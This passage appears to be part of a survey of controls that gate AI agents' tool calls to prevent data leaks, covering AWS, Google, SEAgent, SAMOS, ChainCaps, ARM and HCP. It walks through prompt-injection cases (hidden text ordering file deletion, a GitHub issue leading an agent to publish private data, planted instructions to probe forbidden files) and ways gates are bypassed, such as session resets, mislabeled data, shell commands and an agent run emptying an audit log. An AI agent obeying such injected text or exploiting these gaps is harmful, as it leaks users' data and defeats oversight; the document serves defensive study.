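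AWS sells a gate that enforces Cedar rules as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the gate's full release in March and says customers can use it without changing the agent's code. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, rules can test the user's role, the call's arguments and the time of day. In logging mode, the gate records its decisions without enforcing them, so customers can try a policy on live traffic first.

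AWS Greenlight, in preview since 1 December 2026, helps customers write such rules. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that a language model drafts them from a company's procedures and records. Automated reasoning then uses mathematical logic to check every case at once for conflicts and for routes to resources that the agent should not reach. After people approve the rules, the AgentCore gateway or a sandbox enforces them outside the agent, so fixed rules, rather than a model, decide each call. Greenlight is not strictly a per-call gate, because its rules, like those of Dogwood, another AWS system, can depend on what has already happened in a task.

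Greenlight's proofs are about the rules. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson says that mathematics can show that the rules are consistent, but not that they are right. He also points to limits that AWS's documentation acknowledges. The proofs assume that tools report their actions accurately, so they don't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value also doesn't apply to other spellings.

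Google's semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, use a language model to decide whether to allow a tool call. Google Cloud explains that the model receives the user's prompt, the conversation history, the list of tools and the proposed call. It checks whether the call fits what the user asked for and whether it breaks any of the company's rules, which administrators write in plain English. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a finance agent that reads a document with hidden text telling it to delete the drafts in a folder called Forecasts. The model blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it, so administrators don't need to have written a rule against that specific attack.

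The judge also has evidence about lineage that an attribute rule lacks. If the conversation history includes tool results, the judge could detect that the assistant opened the salary file and that "4,200" appears in it. But when both files are in the context, the judge can only guess which one the model used. An attacker may also have written some of the text the judge reads, and so can try to mislead the judge as well as the agent. Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, quoted by Pogorelec, warns that verdicts may vary and advises customers to review them in a trial mode before enforcing them. The judge does not evaluate streamed responses.

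Some gates combine rules with content checks. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows how a Cedar rule can compare a fixed threshold with a score between 0 and 1 from Guardrails, AWS's content-checking service. The rule's decision is only as reliable as that score.

### The case for fixed rules

A company that buys an agent often can't change the agent's planning loop or memory, but it can usually choose which server the tool calls go through. A gate on that server works with any model and doesn't need to identify why a bad call happened. It blocks a forbidden payment whether the cause was a prompt injection, a misunderstanding or a user's false claim to be the finance chief.

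A gate with fixed rules also gives the same answer whenever the action and attributes are the same. Jing gave three language models 99 requests that the gate denies, through an outside service that did not verify which models were answering. In 4.0% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the model, the majority answer was to run the command immediately. Some answers changed when Jing rewrote the same case for another operating system.

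An auditor can therefore replay a decision from the call, the attributes and the policy in force. AWS argues on its security blog that a checkpoint outside the model can be verified independently of the application's code. Microsoft's toolkit chains its log entries cryptographically, which makes later tampering detectable. The log still has to be out of the agent's reach. In one of Jing's runs without the gate, a test script emptied the log, destroying 47 earlier records.

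Microsoft reports that evaluating typical rules takes less than a millisecond per call. Millstone and colleagues also tried having a second model review the agent's messages instead. This required 930 extra model calls, and 58.6% of runs still failed because the review came after the tools had returned data or made changes.

What a gate with fixed rules guarantees is that every call it lets through satisfies the policy:

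P(c, a) = permit for every call c that the gate passes to a tool,

where P is the policy and a is the set of attributes that the gate looked up for c. For this to protect the data, the agent must have no way around the gate, the attributes must be accurate, the tools must do what they declare, and the policy must express what the company wants. The guarantee then holds whatever the model has read. It says nothing about where the arguments in c came from, and the email to Lena with the body "4,200" satisfies the policy in both the price run and the salary run.

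## Gates that remember what the agent has read

The price run and the salary run end in the same email, but the assistant opens a different file in each. If it opens files through tools behind the gate, the gate handles their contents before the model reads them. The gate can record those reads and check them when the assistant proposes an email, with no change to the assistant. Because the gate can't observe the model's computation, it needs a rule for which earlier reads count as inputs to a call.

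### Rules over paths

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends ABAC from single calls to chains of calls. An administrator of its system, SEAgent, assigns fixed security attributes to every agent, tool and document database. SEAgent records the agents' interactions in a graph as they work. Each policy uses these attributes to describe a path through the graph and specifies whether to block it, ask the user or allow it.

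Suppose Maya's company keeps salaries behind a payroll tool marked "confidential" and prices behind a catalogue tool marked "public". Its policy blocks any path from a confidential tool to an external one. In the salary run, the graph contains the path

payroll tool → assistant → email tool

and SEAgent blocks the email. In the price run, the path starts at the catalogue tool and the email goes out. If the assistant has used both tools, though, the forbidden path exists whatever the email contains, and SEAgent blocks it.

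The graph also covers messages between agents, so a path rule can stop an assistant from getting a forbidden refund through a payments agent. Uppala's threat model excludes this case.

Ji and colleagues want to stop every action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request. Nobody can list the necessary actions in advance, so they use path rules to approximate them. No attack succeeded against SEAgent in their tests, which included AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another collection of prompt injections. SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each tool in its own compartment, completed up to 34% fewer and raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases on tasks with several tools. When several agents worked together, SEAgent raised the rate of achieved goals by up to 10.7% and used over 38% fewer tokens.

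SEAgent's SEMemory component selects and traces the context that agents carry from one round of conversation to the next. SEAgent is more than a drop-in gate to the extent that it decides what an agent remembers. Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy and that agents overstep only when hostile text prompts them to. A path rule would still catch some mistakes that hostile text didn't cause, since it applies regardless of why the agent made the call.

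### Labels on tools

SAMOS, the system in Ntousakis's (2026) Brown University master's thesis, *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, keeps a much smaller record. It is a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers that stores one confidentiality level, high or low, for each session. Whoever builds or deploys a tool gives it two labels, one for the data it reads and one for the places it writes to. Ntousakis chose to label tools because labelling every piece of data is hard at scale.

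The thesis tests this on a real attack on GitHub's MCP server. An attacker posts an issue in a public repository, asking for a chapter of personal information about the repository's author and a list of the author's other projects. The author then asks an agent to deal with the open issues. Without SAMOS, the agent reads the author's private repositories and publishes what it finds. With SAMOS, reading the public issues sets the session to low, and the gateway then blocks the agent from reading a private repository.

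This rule limits what the agent can read after it has read public data, whereas the lattice rule limits where it can write after it has read confidential data. Limiting reads is a sensible defence against injection, because hostile text usually comes from public sources. But once Maya's assistant had opened the price list, it couldn't open the salary file, even to answer a question from Maya. She could avoid this by declaring the session high at the start.

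Ntousakis writes that each later call updates the session to the new level. For confidentiality, the update must be a join, so a high session stays high. Otherwise, the assistant could read the salary file, open the price list to return the session to low, and then email Lena.

A label on a tool also fails when the tool reads both public and private data, as GitHub's file reader does. If Maya's assistant opens both files with `read_file`, a high label restricts the assistant even when it has read only prices, and a low label leaves the salaries unprotected. Ntousakis suggests having the tool report the level of each item it returns, or splitting it into a public and a private tool. Both require changing the tool, and the split also relies on the agent to choose the right one. The thesis reports only this case, so it gives no figure for how much legitimate work SAMOS blocks.

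### A budget for every value

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case close to Maya's. An agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. Each call is permitted, yet the salaries leave the company.

ChainCaps is an MCP proxy of about 1,200 lines of Python. It gives every value a budget, which is the set of sinks the value may still reach. Each entry in the budget names an operation and its scope, such as "write files under this folder", and permission for a wide scope includes any narrower scope within it. The operator writes a manifest for each tool, giving the starting budget of the data the tool reads, the sinks it can use and an upper limit on the budget of anything it produces.

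In Maya's office, the starting budgets might be:

B(salary file) = {show Maya, email Tom}

B(price list) = {show Maya, email Tom, email Lena}

When a tool t turns inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the proxy computes

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where Pass(t) is the limit from the tool's manifest. Suppose the assistant gives both files to a summarising tool that adds no limit of its own. The summary's budget is

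{show Maya, email Tom} ∩ {show Maya, email Tom, email Lena} = {show Maya, email Tom}.

Sending the summary to Lena requires "email Lena", which isn't in the set, so the proxy blocks the call. The assistant can still show the summary to Maya or send it to Tom.

This is the join of reader sets, with operations in place of people. Jiang and colleagues argue that budgets are more compact than labels. With m sinks, a system that gives each possible set of permitted sinks its own label needs 2ᵐ labels, while a budget needs only m yes-or-no entries. The argument applies to single-valued labels such as "secret", but not to reader sets, which are just as compact as budgets.

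#### How the proxy decides what an email derives from

The proxy keeps a graph of the values that go into and come out of each call. The graph links the summary to both files. An email body that the model writes itself may have no such link, because its connection to the files runs through the model rather than through a recorded call.

For that case, the proxy keeps a context budget, which it narrows whenever a value x enters the model's context:

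B_ctx ← B_ctx ∩ B(x).

Before a call, the proxy combines the context budget with the budgets of all values that the graph links to the arguments, and checks that each budget includes the required sink. In the price run, only unrestricted data has entered the context, so the email to Lena passes. In the salary run, the context budget is {show Maya, email Tom}, so the proxy blocks the email. When both files are in the context, the proxy blocks the email in either run. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy cannot determine which words in the context produced an output.

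Under these rules, the context budget is always at least as strict as the budget of anything the model has read. So if every tool result goes into the context, the graph can't block a call that the context budget would allow unless that budget has been reset. After a reset, the graph may still link an argument to an earlier restricted value and block the call.

Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee they call non-amplification. If the proxy allows a call without declassification, then every source that contributed to its arguments had permission for that sink from the start:

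Req(t, a) ∈ Init(o) for every contributing source o,

where Req(t, a) is the sink that tool t needs for arguments a, and Init(o) is the starting budget of source o. The proof is short. Each step computes a budget by intersection, and an intersection can't contain a permission that one of its inputs lacks.

The guarantee assumes that manifests are correct, tools are honest and the proxy can observe data movements. It covers only explicit flows, although once the assistant has read the salary file, the context budget also stops implicit flows to Lena.

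#### Results

Jiang and colleagues ran 56 attack tasks and 26 legitimate ones three times on each of five models. They counted an attack as successful if restricted data reached a sink outside its budget or was used to authorise one.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | Attacks that succeeded with ChainCaps | Legitimate tasks completed with ChainCaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
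| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Without ChainCaps, every model completed all the legitimate tasks. The attacks that still worked with ChainCaps in place mostly involved writing a script to run later or moving data through shell commands, where the proxy observes only part of what happens. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds per call.

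On recorded runs, removing the intersection from the design reduced the block rate for attacks by 17 percentage points, and removing the context budget reduced it by 7. In another comparison, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of the recorded GPT-5.1 attacks, against 16.1% for a simple label scheme modelled on Costa and colleagues' FIDES system. Jiang and colleagues note that this baseline isn't a full copy of FIDES. It uses one simple label per value, so we can infer little from the gap about IFC with reader sets.

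### One budget for the whole session

The context budget is an example of a session budget, a single limit that shrinks with each read and applies to every later call. An operator can use a session budget without a graph. Schneider's two-state monitor, which forbids all messages after a file read, is the simplest version.

Suppose Maya's assistant emails Lena the price list at nine o'clock, opens the salary file at ten and tries to send Lena a corrected price at eleven. The nine o'clock email goes out and the eleven o'clock one doesn't, even though both contain only prices. If the assistant then opens the draft contract, which may go to Lena but not to Tom, the budget becomes

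{show Maya, email Tom} ∩ {show Maya, email Lena} = {show Maya}.

The assistant now can't email anyone for the rest of the session. Like the context label, a session budget overtaints because it treats every call as derived from everything the agent has read so far.

Jiang and colleagues tested the proxy on a set of difficult legitimate tasks, and it wrongly blocked 45% of them. Resetting the budget at the end of each task reduced this to 20%. So the 96% to 100% completion rates in the main test depend heavily on which tasks it contained.

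Resetting the budget is safe only if the agent's context is also empty. If the conversation continues after the reset, the salaries are still in the context, but the budget no longer reflects them. A proxy that leaves the agent unchanged can't clear the conversation, so the operator has to start a new one when the budget is reset. Any notes the agent saved during the earlier task must keep their old budget.

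ChainCaps also allows declassification. Someone with authority can approve a blocked call by issuing a signed token that works once, for that sink and those source values. The payroll department could use one to release the eleven o'clock email after reading it to check that it contains only a price. This restores some of the work lost to blocking, but it requires human review.

### Errors in the manifests

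A budget protects the salary file only if the tool that reads it has the right starting budget. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack and completed every legitimate task when experts wrote the manifests. It blocked 90.9% of attacks with manifests written from a checklist. With naive manifests, it blocked 27.3% and completed only half of the legitimate tasks.

Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, argues that the share of attacks blocked is the wrong measure. If one tool that reads confidential data has permission to send it anywhere, the data can leave through that tool however good the other manifests are. Suppose an operator makes M independent decisions about such tools and gets each one wrong with probability p. The chance that a given decision is right is 1 − p, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)ᴹ, and so the chance of at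 least one harmful error is

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ.

Karunanithi generated catalogues in which 30% of the tools read confidential data, then introduced errors at a rate of 8% and ran attacks through the ChainCaps software.

| Tools in the catalogue | Tools that read confidential data | Attacks blocked | Catalogues with at least one opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 | 92% | 22% |
| 50 | 15 | 92% | 71% |
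| 100 | 30 | 92% | 91% |
| 200 | 60 | 92% | 99% |

The intersection rule didn't help, because it can't remove a permission that the source should never have had. Karunanithi repeated the attacks on OpenAPPA, which labels everything an agent has seen with the audience allowed to read it. The two systems made the same decision on all 488,400 test paths. With 60 independent decisions, the operator's error rate would have to be below one in a thousand to keep the chance of any opening below 5%.

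Real errors are correlated, since an author who misunderstands one tool tends to misunderstand similar ones. Karunanithi had fifteen language models write manifests and found that their mistakes clustered by model. With the company's policy in the prompt, a 200-tool catalogue behaved as though it contained about five independent decisions instead of 60. At the same 8% error rate, the chance of an opening is then about 35%, though each opening usually affects more tools.

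The same models then wrote manifests for 114 real tools from four MCP servers, 93 of which return restricted data. Their manifests blocked 89% of attacks on average, but nine of the fifteen catalogues let at least one attack through. Giving the models the policy reduced that number to six. Twelve of the fifteen models were small, and two of those made most of the errors. With the policy, the three frontier models made one error in 279 decisions, but that error left one catalogue open to an attack, although the catalogue blocked the other 92.

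An opening in these tests is a path that the proxy would accept, so the figures don't estimate how often an attacker would find and use one. But they give operators a reason to test every confidential source against every kind of sink. In one set-up, only 30% of the 200-tool catalogues appeared open when Karunanithi tested web requests alone, because most of the errors involved email and files.

### Stateful rules in AWS Dogwood

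The AWS gate in AgentCore also accepts stateful rules written in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). Dogwood fills an extra attribute from the session's history, and Cedar then decides the request as usual. In that sense, a Dogwood gate still uses ABAC, with past calls among the attributes. NVIDIA is also adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its sandbox for agents. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives a path to such history-based rules as one of the reasons.

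AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists three kinds of event that the gate records. A `request` is a call that the policy authorised, a `response` is a successful result, and an `error` is a call that the policy denied or the tool failed to complete. Rules can require that an event happened within some period, count events, or add up amounts. AWS gives the example of two tools that exclude each other, so that using one blocks the other for two minutes. The same pattern gives Maya's office a session budget, again with shortened names:

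```
// After a request for the salary file, email nobody but Tom.
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h Action::"read_file"::request{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.file: "salaries.xlsx"
    }
}
unless { context.input.to == "tom@office.example" };
```

With this rule, the gate allows the email to Lena in the price run and blocks it in the salary run. It also blocks every other email to Lena for 24 hours after the read, as any session budget would.

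The choice of `request` over `response` matters because AWS records a response shortly after the call completes. An agent that acted quickly might read the file and send the email before the response was recorded. InfoQ describes a similar problem with payments. If an agent makes three transfers of $2,000 at once, a $5,000 cap that adds up responses allows all three because none has been recorded yet, while a cap that adds up requests denies the third.

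The history covers only one session, and the software that calls the gate supplies the session's identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a caller can restart a count by starting a new session. This matters for lineage if an agent program takes a new identifier but keeps its conversation, because the gate's history is then empty while the salaries are still in the model's context. When an operator adds or updates a history-based rule, AWS ends open sessions and tells callers to start new ones, which can cause the same mismatch. The rule's window also can't exceed 24 hours, so a longer conversation outlasts it. The rule matches only reads made through the same gateway under that exact file name.

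Dogwood can also compare a value in a call with one that an earlier tool returned. AWS's example allows a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up in the past hour, which blocks transfers to account numbers the agent made up. This check doesn't show where the model got the number. If the agent has read "4,200" in both the price list and the salary file, a rule that requires the figure to match the price list allows the call whichever source the model copied.

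According to InfoQ, the automated analysis available for plain Cedar rules doesn't work on rules that use history, and checking these rules can take longer as the log grows. The openly released interpreter is for experiments, while AgentCore runs Dogwood for customers. Anyone who builds their own version needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, because rules about past events are reliable only if the log is accurate and complete.

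### What a refusal reveals

A refusal from any of these gates can leak information, as it can with a value search. Suppose a planted instruction tells Maya's assistant to open a file called "Tom-severance.xlsx", which it isn't allowed to read. If the gate returns "permission denied" instead of "file not found", the assistant learns that the file exists and can tell Lena. No data from the file enters the context, so a session budget doesn't shrink.

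Chinaei (2026) calls this kind of leak "causality laundering" in a paper titled *Causality Laundering*. An attacker can also have the agent try many files and use the pattern of refusals to map what the company protects. Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) is a proxy that keeps a graph of calls, results and individual fields within results. It also adds a node for every denied call and links that node to the agent's next call. ARM blocks calls that follow from a denial in this way.

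The link is based only on timing, since the proxy can't tell whether the refusal influenced the model. Chinaei acknowledges that ARM may block a harmless call that happens to follow a refusal and may miss a leak that the agent delays by several steps. Taken literally, the published algorithm would also block every call after the first refusal for the rest of the session, because each blocked call counts as a denied call and causes ARM to block the next one. Chinaei's remark about delayed leaks suggests that the prototype doesn't behave this way.

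Chinaei compared ARM with a simpler check that accepts an argument if it appears anywhere in the agent's tool history, much like the account rule in Dogwood. The test used no language model and ran three attacks, each designed so that blocking it required one feature of the graph. In one, a contact record contained a trusted name and an email address that an attacker had supplied. The simple check accepted the address because a tool had returned it, but ARM blocked it because the operator had marked that field as untrusted. ARM also blocked the other two attacks, which the simple check missed. Chinaei didn't measure how often ARM would block legitimate work.

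Dogwood records denied calls as `error` events, so an operator can get part of the protection by forbidding emails for a few minutes after any such event. Tool failures are also recorded as `error` events, so a network fault while opening the price list would also stop the assistant from emailing Lena.

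## One experiment comparing per-call gates, session budgets and sealed reads

A session budget blocks the assistant from sending Lena her prices because the salaries are in the model's context. If the salaries never entered the context, the assistant could still work with the file and write freely to Lena afterwards. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) compares a system built on this idea with a per-call gate and a session budget.

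Liu published the study in June 2026 and revised it in November. Liu also designed one of the systems compared, the Handle-Capability Protocol (HCP), so the comparison isn't independent. The per-call gate is an access-control list (ACL), a simpler relative of ABAC that checks each call against a list of permitted actions. As with an ordinary attribute rule, its decisions don't depend on what the agent has read. The session budget works like the context budget that Jiang and colleagues built into ChainCaps.

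### Handles, pipes and sealed reads

HCP is a runtime, software that sits between the agent and its tools and carries out every call. When a tool returns data, the runtime stores the data and gives the agent a handle, an opaque reference to it. The runtime also records the user, tool, resource and task that produced the data.

To move stored data into another tool, the agent requests a pipe, naming the handle and the target. The runtime then makes several checks:

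1. The user for whom the agent acts must own the handle, and the handle must not have expired or been revoked.
2. A grant must cover this user, this tool and the resource that the call would affect. The tool's provider determines which resource that is, so the agent can't get around a grant by describing the resource differently.
3. If the action is high-risk, someone must have approved it. Approval alone isn't enough without a grant.
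4. The target must accept the class of the data, such as personal data.

If all the checks succeed, the runtime moves the data itself. Either way, it logs the source handle, the target and the reason for its decision.

Suppose Maya's office has one tool for internal email, which accepts pay data, and another for email to partners, which doesn't. The assistant opens the salary file and receives a handle. It can pipe the file to Tom through the internal tool, but the runtime blocks a pipe to Lena. For these transfers, the runtime can trace the data to its source because the model never had to copy it.

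By default, though, the assistant can also "peek" at a handle, which returns the content, a preview or a summary. Once it has peeked at the salary file, it can type Tom's pay into an email without using the handle. A sealed read prevents this by withholding the content from the model, while still letting the assistant pipe the file to a permitted target.

Sealed reads separate the price run from the salary run even when the assistant has opened both files. If it follows the hidden instruction to quote Tom's pay, it has no figure to type, and the runtime refuses a pipe from the salary file to Lena. If it answers her question from the price list, "4,200" goes out. The context label can stay public because the salaries aren't in the context.

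HCP requires more changes to the agent than a drop-in gate does. The agent has to use HCP's own operations for starting tasks, peeking and piping, and plan around data it may not see. Liu describes HCP as weaker than full information-flow control. HCP checks ownership and data classes when data moves, but it doesn't track the data's influence through the model's reasoning.

### Ten constructed attacks

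The June version tested HCP on ten small attacks against simulated tools. One baseline simply connected the agent to its tools. A second added common precautions, such as warnings about suspicious tool descriptions, an approval prompt for each call and checks on the session. All ten attacks succeeded against the first baseline, six against the second, and none against HCP.

Only two of the ten involved moving data between tools. In one, an agent tried to pipe personal data into a tool that didn't accept it. In the other, one user tried to move data behind another user's handle. Both attempts got past the second baseline, which only issued warnings.

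Liu then disabled HCP's components one at a time. Without grant matching, six of the ten attacks would have succeeded. Removing the handle-ownership check exposed one case, and removing the data-class check exposed another. Most of HCP's perfect score therefore came from checking permissions, which a per-call gate can also do. Liu built each attack to test a particular check, and says the results don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

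### The test on real MCP servers

The November revision uses real MCP servers and adds the ACL and the session budget for comparison. It covers 132 conditions, each pairing a workflow with a form of control. Some of the workflows use a web browser.

The ACL stopped writes that no grant covered. But when the agent had read a secret and then called a tool it was allowed to use, the ACL let the secret through. In Maya's office, this is the email to Lena with Tom's pay in the body. The main outcomes for data movement were:

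| Design | Secret sent to a permitted sink | Unrelated work after the secret was read | Secret with a missing or wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-call ACL | Delivered | Allowed | Delivered |
| Session budget | Stopped | Refused | Delivered |
| Pipes and sealed reads | Stopped through the handle, delivered as known plaintext | Allowed | Delivered |

The budget stopped the leaks but, as expected, blocked unrelated work afterwards. Pipes and sealed reads didn't block that work, but they protect only the copy of the data behind the handle. They don't protect "known plaintext", which is a secret the agent already has as readable text. Suppose Maya typed Tom's pay into the chat earlier in the day. The assistant can write "4,200" in the body of an email to Lena without requesting a pipe. The runtime then has no transfer from the salary file to check and treats the message as an ordinary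 email to an approved partner, even if the file was sealed after Maya typed the figure.

An operator who relies on sealed reads therefore has to find every route by which the same data can reach the model. The salary might also be in an old email, a search result or notes from a previous session. A session budget can cover some of these routes if the gate observes them and labels what they return, but it then restricts the whole session. A sealed read restricts only the data it seals, so it permits more work but leaves unsealed copies unprotected.

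No design prevented the leak when labels were missing or wrong. If the payroll tool returns the salary file labeled as public, the budget doesn't shrink, and piping the file to Lena breaks no rule about data classes. The ACL doesn't use data labels, so it lets the secret through whether they are right or wrong.

Sealed reads also blocked a legitimate display. Maya is allowed to read the salary file, so showing it to her leaks nothing. But an assistant that shows her files by repeating their contents can't do so when the read is sealed. For the same reason, it can't answer a question such as "Who on my team is paid below the band?" unless a separate tool does the calculation. Costa and colleagues' FIDES system, which hides sensitive data from the planning model by storing it in variables, has the same problem.

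### Latency, memory and configuration

HCP's checks take little time. In the June version, Liu ran each operation 50 times on one computer, with all data in memory:

| Operation | Mean time | 95% of runs finished within |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluate a policy | 0.021 ms | 0.054 ms |
| Start a task that reads data | 0.101 ms | 0.201 ms |
| Preview a handle | 0.004 ms | 0.012 ms |
| Pipe data into a write | 0.118 ms | 0.181 ms |

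These times exclude network delays and the time the tools take to run. A pipe also replaces text that the model would otherwise have to generate, so it could save time on long documents, though Liu didn't measure this.

The measurements produced 888 log entries totaling 371,179 bytes, or about 418 bytes each. A runtime of this kind also has to keep the content behind every live handle, so memory use grows with the size of the files the agent opens. The June prototype held grants, handles and logs only in memory, and Liu says it isn't ready for production.

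Someone also has to write the grants and data classes. The ten June cases needed 195 lines of configuration, including 12 grants, 6 approval rules and 4 handle bindings. Liu counted lines rather than hours, so we can't tell how much effort a catalogue of several hundred tools would take.

### Tests with live models

Scripted workflows show what a control does when a model makes a bad call. To find out how often models make such calls, Liu gave 24 tasks, with and without planted instructions, to GPT-6.1 Sol and a DeepSeek model. Liu tested each model in three setups: no controller, the ACL and HCP. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says the model nearly matches GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model at the time.

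GPT-6.1 Sol never attempted what the attacker wanted, even without a controller. The DeepSeek model did, and both controllers blocked every attempt.

The result for GPT-6.1 Sol says nothing about how well either controller would stop it, because there was nothing to stop. It is also weak evidence that the model resists injection. Suppose a model follows 3% of planted instructions, independently from task to task. The chance that it follows none in 24 tasks is

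0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48,

so a test of this size would miss the problem almost half the time. Even a true rate of about 12% would produce no attempts in roughly one such test in 20. A rate of a few per cent isn't far-fetched for a model of this generation. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, scored 97.13% on OpenAI's own test of instructions planted in material the model reads, according to 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*.

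The DeepSeek attempts confirm that both controllers worked on real calls from a live model. A controller with fixed rules should refuse every write outside its grants, so even one successful attempt would have revealed a fault. But there were too few attempts to measure how much either controller reduces attacks. With both models pooled, attack outcomes differed between the ACL and no controller on only three of the 24 tasks, and between HCP and no controller on two. Some DeepSeek sessions never ran, and Liu warns against counting them as failed attacks.

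Liu's significance test compares the observed result with what would happen if the sign of each task's difference were random. Three differences have 2³ = 8 possible sign patterns. Two of those are as extreme as the observed one, with all three differences favouring the controller or all three favouring its absence. The p-value is therefore 2/8 = 0.25, and for two tasks it is 2/4 = 0.50. At least six tasks would have to change in the same direction for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, since 2/2⁶ ≈ 0.03.

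These attempts also don't help us choose between the ACL and HCP, because attack outcomes didn't differ between them on any task. The ACL can only refuse a call that its list doesn't permit, so every attempt it blocked was a forbidden action. None of the blocked attempts involved the harder case, in which the agent uses a permitted email tool to send data it shouldn't. The evidence for that case comes from the scripted workflows.

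### A stronger attacker

Planted instructions that never change are an easy test for a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites its injections according to whether earlier ones worked, found that attacks succeeded more often against many defences that had looked strong against fixed text. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that a more capable automated attacker could reliably trick models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks.

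Liu's follow-up covered 24 new tasks and three more models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash). The attacker had two rounds and knew both its goal and the correct solution to each task. No session reached the attacker's goal, and no model attempted the target action, with or without a controller, so the results can't be used to estimate how many attacks the controllers prevent.

The adaptive attacker also had only two rounds, and one of the tested models wrote the attacks. The 216 combinations of task, model and controller reuse the same 24 tasks, so they aren't 216 independent trials.

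The follow-up was more informative about ordinary work:

| Controller | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, first attack round | Writes outside the grants that took effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68 of 69 | 68 of 72 | 57 of 57 |
| ACL | 60 of 68 | 57 of 70 | 0 of 98 |
| HCP | 59 of 67 | 59 of 70 | 0 of 93 |

The first two columns leave out sessions that hit a limit on turns or tool calls. The last column counts calls from ordinary sessions and both attack rounds.

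Without an attack, task completion fell from 99% to 88% under either controller. GPT-6.1 Sol showed a similar drop in the first study, completing three fewer of the 24 tasks with the ACL and two fewer with HCP, but those differences are too small to establish a loss for that model alone. The ACL has no handles, so its losses must come from the grants. HCP's similar loss suggests that handles added little to it on these tasks.

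### Why the controllers refused ordinary work

Liu derived the grants from the benchmark's reference solutions. A write had to match the reference in selected fields, so a controller could refuse a reasonable action that the solution's author hadn't anticipated. For example, it would stop an assistant from arranging a meeting on a different day from the one in the solution, even if the user wouldn't have minded.

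To check whether the matching was too literal, Liu examined all 241 writes the controllers refused across both studies. In 219 cases, the write differed in substance from every reference action for the same tool, for example because it had a different date, affected a different object or lacked a required field. Only one write was equivalent to a reference action. Six comparisons were inconclusive, and in 15 cases the reference solution didn't use that tool.

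Liu also tried looser rules that ignored differences in date format, city names or capital letters, but they would have admitted none of the 241 writes. One of Liu's checks also showed that ignoring capitals can make a rule treat two different recipients as the same person.

Most of the refused writes would not have achieved an attacker's goal. Liu executed each one separately on a copy of the data as it stood before the call, and only five did. The models also made 13 writes outside the grants when there was no controller and no attack. A count of refused calls therefore greatly overstates the number of attacks a gate has stopped, and many refusals occur because the model departed from the expected solution on its own.

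## Serving documents, memory and database rows through the gate

In Liu's tests on real MCP servers, every design leaked the secret when its label was missing or wrong, and sealed reads failed when the model already had a readable copy. Both failures began when data reached the model without a correct label. An operator can prevent many such failures by making the gate the agent's only route to company data. The gate then supplies the agent's documents, memories and database rows as well as checking its calls. The operator has to change how the agent retrieves data and stores memories, so the gate can no longer be added as a drop-in component.

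For the gate to know what could have gone into an email, six conditions have to hold:

1. Only the gate has credentials for reading. The assistant has no password of its own for the file server, the search index or the database.
2. Every source has a label, and so does every part of it that the agent can retrieve separately, such as a passage from a document or a row from a table.
3. Each result arrives with its label in a form that the model can't write or alter.
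4. Trusted software, rather than the model, joins these labels into the context label.
5. Data keeps its label when the agent saves it to memory, caches it or passes it to a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the work.
6. Before a call runs, the gate checks it against the context label.

In Maya's office, the gate would return the salary file with the label {Maya, Tom}, and the context label would narrow to match. ChainCaps already meets the fourth and sixth conditions for data that passes through its proxy. None of the systems below meets all six, but each provides some of the missing parts.

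### Finding routes around the gate

Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, studies a gate that releases an action only if it has a short-lived, signed approval for exactly that action. Wang also describes how an operator can test whether agents have a way around such a gate:

1. Call the protected service directly, using the credentials the agent really runs with.
2. Stop the gate and confirm that no other worker can still carry out the protected operation.
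3. Compare the gate's records with the service's own records and account for any differences.

Wang wrote these tests for actions that change something, but they work equally well for reads. In Maya's office, the operator would log in as the assistant and try to open the salary file on the file server. The operator would then switch off the gate, start a new session and ask the assistant a question whose answer is only in the salary file. If the assistant answers correctly, it has another route to the data. That route might be an old search index, a shell command, or a fallback that skips the gate when the gate doesn't respond.

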